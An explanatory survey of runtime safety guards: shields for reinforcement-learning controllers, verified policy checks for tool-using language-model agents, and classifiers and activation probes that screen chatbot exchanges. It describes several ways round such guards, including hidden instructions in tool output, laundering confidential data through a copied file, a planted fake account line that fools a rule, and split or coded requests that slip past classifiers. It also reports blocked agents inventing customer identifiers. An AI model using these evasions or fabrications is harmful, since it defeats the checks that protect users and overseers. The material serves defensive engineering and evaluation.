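The trees have 9 to 553 times fewer nodes than the grids have cells, and most of the reductions are between 10-fold and 100-fold. Memory use falls by less, because a node stores a question and its branches, while a cell needs only a few bits. Brorholt and colleagues chose the grid sizes by eye so that the shields looked similar in both sets of coordinates, which makes the comparison between them approximate. This hardly matters for the bouncing ball, where the number of cells fell by a factor of 800.

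### Automatic synthesis with Uppaal Coshy

Uppaal Coshy, a tool within the modelling software Uppaal, automates most of this work. *UPPAAL COSHY* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool produces a shield from a model, a safety rule and a grid. To find out where an action may lead from a cell, Coshy simulates the action from evenly spaced points in that cell. If the outcome is random, it can repeat each simulation several times.

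A second program, CAAP, compresses the shield. It starts with a single cell and expands it into a rectangle as long as all the cells inside allow the same actions. The rectangle may not overlap a finished one or cut a neighbouring region into pieces that would need more than one rectangle. The program repeats this until rectangles cover the whole grid. The compressed shield allows exactly the same actions as the original.

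| System | Cells | Regions after compression | Time to build | Time to compress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 1,430,000 | 2,972 | 218 s | 53 s |
| Voltage converter | 136,800 | 571 | 1,430 s | 21 s |
| Random walk | 40,000 | 60 | 82 s | 1.5 s |
| Water tank | 168 | 24 | 0.1 s | 0.1 s |

Half of the bouncing ball's cells were easy to merge because they describe a ball that has already stopped, which is the failure. Using energy as a coordinate helped here too by reducing the grid to 1,300 cells, which took 5 seconds to build and compressed to 79 regions.

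Because Coshy relies on simulation, it can miss a rare path to failure, so its shields are not proven safe. The 2024 experiments also used sampling. Researchers use sampling because it is faster. In an earlier study of the bouncing ball, sampling took 19 minutes, while an analysis guaranteed to find every reachable cell took 41 hours. Brorholt and colleagues test Coshy's finished shields by running each shielded system 10,000 times. No run was unsafe, so with 99% confidence the chance of an unsafe run is below about 0.053% for each system. This bound applies only to runs like the simulated ones.

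### Analysing only the next decision

Even a compact shield requires analyzing every state beforehand, including many the system will never visit. In *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020) instead analyze states at runtime, and only those the system is about to reach. They also point out that searching a huge stored shield can cause delays.

The method uses the time between decisions to calculate risks. A robot in a corridor, for example, doesn't have to choose a direction until the next crossing. While it travels there, a program works out where the robot and the other vehicles might be when it arrives, looks a fixed number of steps beyond that, and calculates the risk of each possible choice. If another vehicle turns in the meantime, the program can update the result.

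*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) measured how long the analysis takes in a two-player version of the game Snake. For up to 17 steps ahead, all 200 analyses finished within a second. At 20 steps, the average was still under a second, but the slowest took about three. The time grows exponentially with the number of steps. Close to 30 steps, the average was more than ten seconds and the slowest analyses took minutes.

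By comparison, Jansen and colleagues needed roughly six hours to compute an offline shield that looked ten steps ahead. If each online analysis takes one second and a lookup takes almost no time, the offline shield takes less total time after about 21,600 decisions. A fleet of robots on a fixed floor plan would soon make that many, but a robot that often moves to new buildings might not do so before its shield became useless.

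Online shielding also has no guaranteed limit on its running time. Könighofer and colleagues therefore recommend it only where the system can do something else, such as wait, if the analysis isn't finished in time. A warehouse robot can usually stop at a crossing until the analysis finishes, but a car on a motorway can't stop and wait.

The Snake experiments also showed that a policy can come to depend on its shield. Könighofer and colleagues trained one policy with a shield and one without, then tested each for 1,000 games with a shield and 1,000 without. With a shield at runtime, the shield-trained policy won 906 games and the other won 913. Without one, the shield-trained policy won only 698, while the other won 870. Because the shield had blocked dangerous actions during training, the first policy had not experienced their consequences or learned to avoid them. Penalising it during training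 for every blocked action raised its unshielded wins from 698 to at most 776. Anyone who trains a policy under a shield should therefore expect to keep the shield on after deployment.

### Running the shield only where the policy may fail

Some shields check each action against logical formulas and calculate a replacement if necessary, rather than just looking up an entry. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) tests shields with 1,000 such formulas in two environments. In Particle World, a simulated agent moves around obstacles towards a target, and in Mapless Navigation, a robot finds its way through an unknown area using only its own sensors.

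In Particle World, the five best of more than 250 trained policies had no collisions in 100 trials. But a formal verifier found inputs for which each of them would act unsafely, so they needed a shield. Running the shield at every step made an episode take 31 to 40 times as long, although it changed only 5% to 11% of the actions.

Corsi and colleagues therefore look for regions of the input space where the policy is already safe, and switch the shield off there:

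1. A program divides the input space into regions and uses random samples to estimate which are safe.
2. A formal verifier checks every region that seems safe. If it finds an unsafe input, the program marks the region as unsafe.
3. The program merges the unsafe regions, of which there were about 60,000 in Particle World, into a smaller number of larger ones. Some safe inputs end up inside them, so the shield runs more often than necessary but the method stays sound.
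4. At runtime, the system checks whether the current input lies in an unsafe region, and runs the shield only if it does.

They also tried rewriting the unsafe regions as a short logical formula, but this made the runtime check slightly slower, so they left it out of the measurements. The table gives the range over five policies for each benchmark. Overhead is the running time relative to the same policy without a shield.

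| Benchmark | Overhead with shield always on | Steps with shield on under the new method | Overhead under the new method | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle World | 31–40× | 29–45% | 13–22× | 41–65% |
| Mapless Navigation | 4.4–4.8× | 1–62% | 1.5–3.6× | 21–71% |

The share of time saved is more informative than the absolute overhead, which depends on the number of formulas. Checking which region an input belongs to also takes time. One Mapless Navigation policy needed the shield in only 1.3% of steps but still took 1.6 times as long as without the shield, presumably because of this check. The guarantee applies to the Particle World results but not to Mapless Navigation, where Corsi and colleagues skipped the formal verification to save time, so the regions are only probably safe.

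The saving lasts only until the policy changes. An ordinary shield works with any policy, but the map of safe regions describes how one neural network behaves, and retraining may change that behaviour in any region. In Particle World, verifying the regions took between 1.4 and 2.3 hours per policy on a cluster with 160 processors. With a new policy, the shield has to run at every step until developers have verified the regions again.

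## Rules proved in advance and checked at each action

Shields grow with the number of states, but a one-line formula can cover infinitely many states, as v²/(2b) does for the braking car. If engineers prove in advance that obeying the formula keeps the system safe, the guard only has to plug in the current values. For software agents, a short program or list of rules may replace the formula and determine whether an agent may send an email or delete a file.

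### From a proof to a runtime check

ModelPlex is a method for deriving such a formula from a proof about a controller. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, illustrate it with a deliberately crude car, which must keep its position p above zero. The controller sets the velocity v directly and runs at least once every T seconds. Instead of modelling one particular controller, engineers describe a whole family of them, whose members may choose any velocity that satisfies

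p + Tv > 0

Even if the car keeps this velocity for the full T seconds, its position p stays positive. So if p is positive at one decision, it is still positive at the next, and by induction it stays positive however long the trip lasts. KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software with physical motion, can check this argument.

ModelPlex then derives a test for whether the family could have made a given decision. For this car, the new velocity must satisfy the inequality, and the controller must reset its clock and leave the recorded position unchanged. If a neural network's decisions pass the test, the proof applies to them, even though nobody has analysed the network. For example, with p = 10 metres and T = 0.5 seconds, the guard allows a velocity of −15 m/s, which leaves the car at 2.5 metres or more, and blocks −25 m/s.

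Prebet and colleagues also proved a condition for a more realistic model, in which one car follows another in a single lane. The car in front may do anything within its physical limits, and the follower's reaction time may vary up to T. If the follower will still be moving at its next decision, the condition is the same as the safe-gap formula of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, except that it uses the proposed acceleration instead of the highest possible one. In the earlier example, the car approaching a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s therefore needs a gap of 27.0 metres to hold its speed, instead of 27.8.

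Engineers can also use the condition offline and try to prove that a particular neural network always satisfies it. For the crude car, they would need to prove that, for every positive p, the network chooses a velocity v with p + Tv > 0. This method, called VerSAILLE, makes the runtime check and the fallback unnecessary, but the proof covers only that network.

Prebet and colleagues applied this verification to a network that chooses between braking, holding speed and accelerating. It took 3.6 hours and found unsafe decisions that led to 538 crashes in the simulator's default environment. For a second network, which they had intended as an improvement, it took 1.9 hours and found decisions that led to 4,852 crashes, so neither network should drive without a guard.

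The simulator also differed from the specification used in the proof. In the specification, "brake" always slows a moving car. In the simulator's default settings, it only lowers the target speed, so a car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 gets a new target of 15 and speeds up. The proof doesn't cover that case, so the researchers changed the setting and trained new networks. ModelPlex can produce a second test that detects when the surroundings stop behaving as the model assumes, but in this simulator the test would have failed in most states, so they had to weaken it.

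### VeriGuard: verified policy code

Language-model agents, which act by calling software tools, have no equations of motion, and their safety rules usually begin as sentences. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, describe a system that turns such sentences into verified code. The offline phase has four steps:

1. A language model receives a request, such as a ban on emails to addresses outside the company. It writes a Python function that allows or denies an action, along with conditions that must hold before and after the function runs.
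2. The system lists ambiguities in the request for the user to resolve. If no user is available, it picks the most plausible reading.
3. It generates tests and revises the function until the function passes them.
4. Nagini, a program verifier, tries to prove that the function always meets its conditions. If the proof fails, the error goes back to the language model for another attempt.

At runtime, the finished function checks each action before the agent carries it out. Miculicich and colleagues tested this with four language models on a benchmark of attacks, such as malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. On average, 50% to 64% of attacks succeeded without a defence, depending on the model, and none succeeded with VeriGuard. Task success under attack rose for three of the models (from 42% to 63% for Gemini 2.5 Flash) and fell from 89% to 85% for Claude Sonnet 4.

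It is unclear how much the proofs contributed to this. A simpler guard, which used a language model to check whether each action complied with the policy, also stopped every attack. However, agents completed only 40% to 68% of their tasks with it, compared with 57% to 85% with VeriGuard. When Miculicich and colleagues added VeriGuard's components one at a time, the attack success rate reached zero before they added formal verification. The proofs may still prevent errors that this benchmark doesn't contain.

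The higher task success may come largely from the feedback agents receive after a block. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, agents completed 45% of tasks when the guard silently stopped the offending tool call, and 63% when it also identified the broken rule and prompted the agent for a new plan. When the guard prompted for a new plan without stopping the call, 12% of attacks succeeded.

### Tether: rules that keep track of data

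A guard that checks each action separately can miss harm that results from several actions together. Suppose a company lets an agent read a confidential inventory and upload a status report. The agent could copy the inventory into the report file, then upload it with the same command it uses for a normal report. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard that prevents this by tracking where data has gone.

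Every file has a confidentiality label, from lowest to highest: Public, Internal, Sensitive or Secret. A copy gets at least the label of the original. When the agent reads a file with a higher label than its working memory, the memory's label rises to match. In the example, the copying makes the report Sensitive, so the guard allows the first upload and blocks the second, although the two commands are identical.

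The text of a command often doesn't reveal what the command will do, especially if it runs a script. The system therefore runs each command on a disposable layer over the file system, records the command's requests to the operating system (its *system calls*) and holds back any network traffic. It translates this record into a sequence of abstract actions of 11 kinds, including read, copy and upload. If the policy allows every action, the system makes the changes permanent and releases the traffic. Otherwise it discards both.

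Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof checker, so the rules that run are the same ones that the proofs are about. They proved seven properties of a policy with 24 rules, for sequences of actions of any length. One property is that if the agent starts without Secret data, its working memory never acquires any. The core of the proof is an induction:

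- Suppose the memory's label is at most Sensitive.
- Only reading a file or receiving network data can raise the label, and the policy blocks both if the data is Secret.
- So the new label is the higher of two labels that are each at most Sensitive, and is itself at most Sensitive.

A language model wrote the proofs, but this doesn't weaken them, because Lean checks every step.

The proofs start from abstract actions, so they don't show that the system translates system calls into those actions correctly. If the system misses a copy, a file keeps a label that is too low and the guard may allow its upload. Sistla and colleagues tested the translation with randomly generated workflows and with an AI agent that tried to break the rules. The agent's success rate fell from 40% against an early version to zero after two rounds of fixes. The early version had gaps such as ignoring hard links (second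 names for the same file).

Sistla and colleagues then replayed recorded coding sessions from two benchmarks. The guard stopped all 344 attacks within its scope and raised false alarms in 4.7% of 1,590 harmless sessions. A language-model guard with the same policy in its instructions stopped 89% of the attacks and raised false alarms in 3.5% of the harmless sessions. However, they had refined their policy on traces from these benchmarks, so false alarms may well be more common on new tasks. The recordings also couldn't show whether a live agent would have recovered from a block and finished its task.

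The guard's perfect score applies only to sessions within its scope. Sistla and colleagues count 28% of sessions in one benchmark and 22% in the other as requiring a judgement about content, such as whether code in a file that the agent may edit is malicious. A trained classifier might be able to make that judgement, but a rule about data flow can't. Many other sessions involve databases or background processes, which the guard can block entirely but can't analyse. Tracing system calls also slowed the experiments considerably, though Sistla and colleagues don't say by how much.

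### PolicyGuide: a compiled workflow with a language model as judge

Some policies require steps in a certain order. A phone company's support manual may tell an agent to diagnose a fault, ask the customer to change a setting and then check that the change worked. The customer makes the change, so there may be no tool call for a guard to block. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) compiles such policies offline into a graph of steps. A language model writes the graph, and software checks its structure, for example whether every step is reachable. Kang and colleagues also compared the result with the policy by hand.

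At runtime, a second language model acts as a verifier. Before the agent replies to each customer message, the verifier follows the graph from the last recorded position to the first step that the conversation hasn't satisfied. It then passes that step to the agent to carry out.

Kang and colleagues prove a theorem about an ideal verifier, which never makes mistakes and whose decisions are binding. It keeps the agent within the procedure if and only if it runs before every action that could be the agent's first departure from the procedure. The real system, PolicyGuide, doesn't meet these conditions, because its verifier is a language model that can misjudge a step and normally runs only once per customer message. The system blocks the first unauthorised change to an account after each message, but lets the change through if the agent immediately tries again. PolicyGuide is therefore not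 sound, and the evidence for it comes from measurements.

With GPT 5.4 as both agent and verifier, the share of tasks that the agent completed correctly in all four attempts rose from 0.42 to 0.62, averaged over airline, retail and phone-company tasks. Most of the gain came from the phone-company tasks, where the share rose from 0.19 to 0.61. The retail gain, from 0.60 to 0.61, was not statistically significant. In a separate airline test, simulated customers lied to obtain changes that the policy forbids. They succeeded in 8.7% of attempts, compared with 20% when the agent had no guide.

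The offline work clearly helped. On 40 phone-company tasks, the share was 0.675 with the graph and 0.35 when the same verifier worked from the original policy text. But the checks still added considerable time and expense. Conversations took about 5.5 times as long with the guide as without it (194 seconds instead of 35 for retail), and the verifier cost between $0.34 and $0.56 per task.

### Getting from a written policy to a correct decision

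A proof can succeed even if the rule it checks doesn't match the intended policy. Suppose a policy forbids emails to outsiders, and a language model writes both a function and a condition that consider only the "to" field. The proof succeeds because the function meets the condition, but the agent can still add an outsider in the "cc" field. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge this problem and rely on users to check that the conditions express what they meant.

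In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) present FORGE, a guard that evaluates rules written in Datalog, a logic-based database language. FORGE guarantees that an action the rules deny never takes place, as long as every relevant action passes through it and the facts it receives are accurate. They add that using a language model to translate a written policy into rules carries no formal guarantee, and they recommend checking that every requirement in the policy has a rule and that every rule comes from a requirement.

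There is little evidence on how often these translations go wrong. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, cites a benchmark in which GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. Its translations were grammatically valid in 96.1% of cases but had the right meaning in only 24.8%. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and planning problems are not safety policies, so current models may do much better at writing rules. But a verifier can't detect this kind of error, because a rule with the wrong meaning can still be valid.

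A correct rule can still give the wrong result if its inputs are wrong. For the email rule, VeriGuard's function needs a list of recipients, but the agent's instructions and plans may be free text, so VeriGuard uses a language model to extract the values at runtime. The prompt for this step includes an example in which the text gives one recipient's address but only the name of another, and the model is supposed to return an address for both. If the model guesses wrong, the function checks a different address from the one the email goes to. The language model call also takes far longer than running a short function.

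Engineers can avoid some of this risk by reading values directly from the tool call when it contains them as separate fields. That doesn't work for a rule about something that appears only in conversation, such as whether the customer gave a valid reason for cancelling.

### What agent records leave out

Many rules, such as a ban on deleting files without approval, depend on earlier events. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tested five such rules on recorded agent sessions. Each rule requires approval before one kind of risky action, such as a payment or a deletion. The rules flagged 70% of successful attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of hidden malicious instructions, and 72% of attacks in STAC, a benchmark of harm spread over several steps. They also flagged 29% of AgentDojo's harmless sessions, which is far too many for a guard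 that blocks actions automatically.

The rate of false alarms was high mostly because the records contain so few approvals. They appear in none of the 6,899 AgentDojo sessions and in six of the 483 STAC attacks. A rule that requires approval therefore flagged almost every risky action, as a list of keywords would have. In AgentDojo the user sends only one message, so they have no chance to approve anything. In τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, 52.5% of sessions contain an approval before the agent changes any data. Neither AgentDojo nor STAC records times, so nobody can use them to test time limits, such as accepting only approvals from the past 24 hours.

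The rules worked better where the record contained the necessary information. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, a rule against all unapproved transfers flagged 79% of successful attacks and 44% of harmless sessions. A narrower rule, against transfers to accounts that hadn't appeared earlier in the customer's data, flagged 70% of successful attacks and 24% of harmless sessions. There were only 25 harmless banking sessions, but the narrower rule also raised fewer false alarms in a similar comparison on 700 sessions from many models.

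Relying on the record gives attackers a new target. Kekatos and colleagues planted one line, formatted like genuine account data, that named the attacker's account. The rule then accepted 94% of the sessions it had previously flagged. They fixed this by making the rule trust an account only if it came from the response to a lookup the agent had made. The planted line then never worked, and neither detection nor false alarms changed. An attacker who controls the tool that answers the lookup could still get past the rule.

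These results show which recorded sessions a rule would have flagged, but a live agent might react to a block by trying something else. Kekatos and colleagues recommend that benchmarks record twelve fields for every event, including its time, its source, any approval, and the state before and after.

### Why the overhead figures are hard to compare

Dantas and colleagues looked for overhead figures for six systems that enforce rules on agents. Only AgentSpec had a figure in milliseconds, and that was for evaluating a single rule. None of the 38 studies in the survey, which include VeriGuard, reported how much longer a whole task took. Palumbo and colleagues and Kang and colleagues, whose work is not in the survey, do report this.

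| System | Measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | One rule | milliseconds |
| FORGE, customer service | One check (median) | under 1 ms |
| FORGE, customer service | Whole task (median) | less than 7% longer |
| FORGE, drug-safety research | Whole task | about 20% longer |
| FORGE, summarising and emailing documents | Whole task | 35–104% longer |
| PolicyGuide | Whole task | 5.5–5.8 times as long |

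The FORGE results show why the time for one check is a poor guide to the total delay. Suppose an agent takes 40 seconds over a task and the guard makes 20 checks of one millisecond each. The checks add 0.02 seconds, or 0.05%. If the guard blocks one action and the agent needs two more three-second calls to a language model to find another way, those calls add 6 seconds, or 15%. The delay therefore depends heavily on how often the guard blocks an action, which varies with the policy, the tasks and the agent.

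In the document tasks, the difference in time between the agents with and without FORGE also partly reflects different work. Half of the scenarios contained an attack. In these, the agent without FORGE always obeyed the malicious instructions and sent the secret file, while FORGE blocked the other agent, which then had to respond to the refusal.

Measurements of delay are also of little use without the share of tasks that agents complete. In an experiment on τ-bench by Dantas and colleagues, a guard stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When the guard blocked one route, the agents often invented customer identifiers to try another. The experiment used only two fairly small language models, and nobody has replicated its exact figures. With FORGE, by contrast, average success on the customer-service tasks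 rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for retail. Palumbo and colleagues used much stronger models, and their guard explains each refusal, which may account for part of the difference.

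## Trained classifiers and probes for language models

Developers of language models train small classifiers to make distinctions that no rule about data flow can, such as whether a chemistry question is homework or part of a plan to poison someone. The classifier scores each prompt or response, and the guard blocks those that score above a threshold.

### From a written policy to an error rate

Most of the work takes place in the offline phase, which usually has five steps:

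1. Developers write a policy, or *constitution*, that describes which content to block and which to allow.
2. A language model generates example conversations on both sides of that line.
3. Each example gets a label, either from the part of the policy it illustrates or from a large model that judges it.
4. Developers train a small model to predict the labels, then choose the threshold.
5. Red-teamers, people who attack the system on the developer's behalf, search for harmful requests that get through.

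Anthropic repeated much of this process for the biology classifier of Claude Fable 5, a model it had released in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company spent several weeks rewriting the constitution to exempt more harmless uses, asking experts to comment on it, producing new training data and retraining the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the retrained classifier diverted about 85% fewer biology requests from Fable 5 than the previous version.

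None of these steps produces a proof, because nobody has a formal definition of a harmful conversation. Developers instead use test data to measure the share of harmful cases that the classifier misses and the share of harmless cases that it blocks.

The share of harmless requests that a classifier wrongly blocks has to be very low because harmful requests are rare. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the harmless ones, then out of a million requests it blocks 90 harmful ones and about 1,000 harmless ones. More than nine in ten of its blocks are mistakes.

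Training a small classifier takes little computing power. *JavelinGuard* (Datta and Rajasekar, 2025) lists nine guard classifiers with roughly 230 to 640 million parameters, each trained in one to about four hours on a single graphics processor. Writing the policy and attacking the trained classifier take much longer.

### Distilling a large guard into a small one

*Distillation* means training a small model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. The teacher can supply *hard labels*, which are plain verdicts, or *soft labels*, which are probabilities. Suppose the teacher puts the probability of harm at 0.95 for one prompt and 0.55 for another. Hard labels would mark both as harmful and hide the difference. With soft labels, if the teacher's probability is q and the student's is p, the student's penalty is

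−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

This is lowest when p equals q, so the student learns to be unsure about the same prompts as its teacher.

da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, used hard labels to build guards that run on ordinary processors. Their teacher was Llama Guard 3, an open guard model with 8 billion parameters. It sorted about 97,000 prompts into seven categories of harm or marked them as safe, and several kinds of student learned to give the same answers. They then tested the models on 5,761 harmful and 600 harmless prompts that the teacher had not labelled.

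| Model | Parameters | Harmful prompts blocked | Harmless prompts blocked | Median time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (teacher) | 8 billion | 73.6% | 4.8% | not measured |
| Qwen2.5 student | 0.5 billion | 70.8% | 3.8% | 128 ms |
| DistilBERT student | 66 million | 77.1% | 10.3% | 24 ms |

The times are for a six-core desktop processor. On two virtual cores, the DistilBERT student still took 28 milliseconds. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues didn't time the teacher, but they cite earlier work in which guards of this kind took seconds per request on ordinary processors. The Qwen2.5 student's time is for a compressed version, which was somewhat less accurate than the version in the other columns.

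The DistilBERT student is about 120 times smaller than its teacher and blocks more harmful prompts, but it also blocks twice as many harmless ones. It may simply block prompts more readily, rather than being better at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones. All three models let through roughly a quarter of the harmful prompts, most of which were chosen to be difficult.

A student model also learns its teacher's mistakes. Two of the training datasets contained only harmful prompts, so when the teacher marked one of these as safe, da Cruz Filho and colleagues replaced the label or dropped the prompt. They could make these corrections only where they already knew the right answer. The balance of the examples mattered more. About two-thirds were safe, and some kinds of harm were rare, so they gave the rare categories extra weight in training. A small test network blocked 49% of harmful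 prompts with this weighting and 26% without it.

The teacher labelled prompts offline at 3.4 per second on a small graphics processor, which took 7.9 hours in total. Guarding the first 97,000 live prompts with the teacher would take the same amount of work. If a second on either processor costs the same, the DistilBERT student breaks even after about 105,000 prompts, not counting the time to train it.

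Distillation can even remove the need for a separate guard. In *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings*, Alfarra, Pinneri and colleagues (2026) start with a language model and a guard that replaces unsafe answers with a refusal. They then train about 100 *soft prompts*, lists of numbers placed before each user's message, so that the model alone behaves like the two together. This adds less than 1% to memory use and less than 10% to computation, whereas a separate guard roughly doubles both. The method suits phones, which may not have room for a second model.

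Alfarra and colleagues prove that the average score of the two systems on any test, with scores between −1 and 1, differs by at most twice the *total variation distance* between their outputs, which is the largest difference in the probability that the systems give to any set of responses. Like the guarantee of a Safety Net in collision avoidance, the theorem covers only agreement with the original system, so the new system can still give harmful answers that the original guard would have missed. The soft prompts also work only with the model they were trained on, and without an independent guard, an attack that changes the model's behaviour doesn't have to get past anything else.

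Training a model to copy a stronger model's refusals can also make it less safe. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three small chatbots on a stronger model's responses to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. All three then gave unsafe answers more often in a separate test, although one of the increases was not statistically significant. The worst rise was from 5.0% to 21.6%. Removing the teacher's more nuanced responses and keeping its plain refusals reduced or reversed the damage. The study trained chatbots rather than separate guards, but developers who distil a guard have the same reason to test it directly instead of relying on its teacher's results.

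### Classifying the whole exchange

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic made its safeguard against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons harder to evade and able to run with less compute. The earlier version used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's response, and each received only that part of the conversation.

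This left two gaps. An attacker could scatter a harmful request through a long, harmless-looking text and have the model reassemble it, or have the model answer in coded language that made sense only to someone who had read the prompt. Such attacks usually make the model less capable. On a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly without an attack, and 49% and 32.3% under two such attacks. But the large difference between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce the model's capability less.

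An *exchange classifier* closes both gaps by judging the response together with the prompt. It first checks the prompt alone. As the model writes its response, the classifier checks each new batch of tokens (words or parts of words) in the context of everything before it, and it can stop the response partway through. The system saves its calculations on the prompt, so it doesn't have to reprocess it for each batch.

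Red-teamers found 2 serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts against this system, about half the rate for the earlier one, where they found 13 in 695,000. But the exchange classifier took 50% more compute to run, because a larger model now processed the responses.

### Sending only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier

To reduce the cost, Cunningham and colleagues used a *cascade*, in which a cheap classifier checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a more expensive classifier. If the first stage costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂, and the *escalation rate* e is the share of exchanges that the first stage passes on, the average cost per exchange is

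c₁ + e × c₂

In the first cascade, the first stage used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. Average compute was therefore 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times that of running the second stage on everything, and the first stage made up 0.33/0.43, or 77%, of the total.

The whole system cost 5.4 times less than the single exchange classifier, but only part of this saving came from the cascade. Newer models and more efficient software had already made the second-stage classifier about three times cheaper, which leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the cascade. The formula gives 2.3 (1/0.43), and rounding in the published figures may explain part of the difference.

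A cascade works because the first stage can raise many false alarms without refusing harmless exchanges. It sends the exchanges it flags to the second stage, which can clear them. A missed attack is harder to correct because it never reaches the second stage. If the first stage catches 98% of attacks and the second catches 95% of those, the cascade catches about 93%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in their internal collection.

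### A probe inside the model

The first stage used most of the compute, so the next step was to reduce that to almost nothing. While a language model writes, it produces *activations*, the intermediate numbers in each layer of its network. A *probe* is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input, which avoids running a second language model over the text.

Cunningham and colleagues used a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight and sums the results. They estimate that running such a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, would take about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion operations, roughly 21,000 times as many.

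Such a probe is difficult to train because each label describes a whole exchange, but the probe has to score every token. Suppose two conversations begin with the same harmless question about vaccines, and only one later turns to weapons. Ordinary training labels the question "harmful" in one conversation and "harmless" in the other, which pushes the probe towards giving it a 0.5 probability of being harmful.

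The solution has two parts. The first is smoothing, which averages the probe's scores over the last 16 tokens. If one token scores 8 and the other 15 score −2, the average is about −1.4, so a single odd token doesn't trigger the guard. Sixteen tokens that each score 1 have a higher average, 1. At runtime, the system mixes each new score into a running average, so it has to store only one number.

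The second part is a weighted loss. If z_t is the smoothed score at token t, the error at that token gets the weight

w_t = exp(z_t) / Σ exp(z_s)

where the sum runs over all the tokens s in the exchange that have a score. Take three points in a conversation with scores of −3, 0 and 3. Equal weighting would give each a third of the total, but this formula gives them 0.2%, 4.7% and 95%. In a harmful conversation, the probe can therefore give the innocent opening a low score at almost no penalty. In a harmless conversation, a confident false alarm gets nearly all the weight, which is appropriate because a single alarm is enough to stop the response.

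Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work they had not used for training. They set each classifier's threshold so that it blocked 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. Using activations from every layer, the probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks. It did better than the first-stage classifier it was meant to replace, and nearly as well as the second-stage one. Smoothing and weighting each helped, and using both worked best. These experiments used soft labels from a larger classifier, but hard labels gave similar results.

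The probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the other classifiers did. A probe is also specific to one model, so it may stop working properly when developers update that model.

### The final system and its red-teaming

The final system combines the probe with a larger classifier, built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe checks every exchange and escalates those above a threshold. For these, the system calculates

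final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

For example, if the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −1, the final score is 0.65. Averaging helps because the two make different mistakes. Their scores on attacks were less closely correlated than those of two language-model classifiers, and adding the probe improved the large classifier more than adding a second language model did.

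In December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues ran this system for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a *shadow deployment*, which records what a guard would have done without letting it act. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic. Since the probe uses almost no compute, the system's average compute was about 0.055 times that of the second stage, roughly an eighth of the first cascade's 0.43.

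A cascade that uses this little compute is more sensitive to changes in traffic. Doubling the escalation rate would double the final system's compute but raise the first cascade's by only 23%, from 0.43 to 0.53.

| System | Computing cost (earlier system = 100) | Real traffic refused | Red-teaming attempts | Serious vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 |
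| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 |
| First cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 |

An earlier published version of the classifiers added 23% to the compute needed to run the protected model. If the first system in the table added as much, the final one adds about 0.8%. The final system refuses slightly more often, in about one in 2,000 exchanges compared with one in 2,800 for the first cascade. The first row of the table is a fairer baseline for the refusal rate because it uses Cunningham and colleagues' own implementation, though they compare their 0.05% with the 0.38% of the earlier published version.

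Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours looking for a single method that would get the final system to give detailed answers to eight test questions about weapons. A vulnerability counted as serious if it worked on more than five of the questions and the answers scored at least half as high as an unguarded model's. The red-teamers found one serious vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find, and no method that worked on all eight questions.

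The vulnerability rates are weaker evidence than the compute figures. Anthropic organised the tests of its own system, although outsiders carried out the attacks for rewards of up to $35,000. The four systems received different amounts of testing, and Anthropic changed half of the questions and the reward scheme partway through. If the final system were only as robust as the first cascade, testers would find 1.7 serious vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about half the time. The results therefore show that adding the probe didn't obviously weaken the system, but not that it made the system more robust.

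Test results for the first cascade also depended on who tested it. No participant in the reward programme found a method that worked on all eight questions, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

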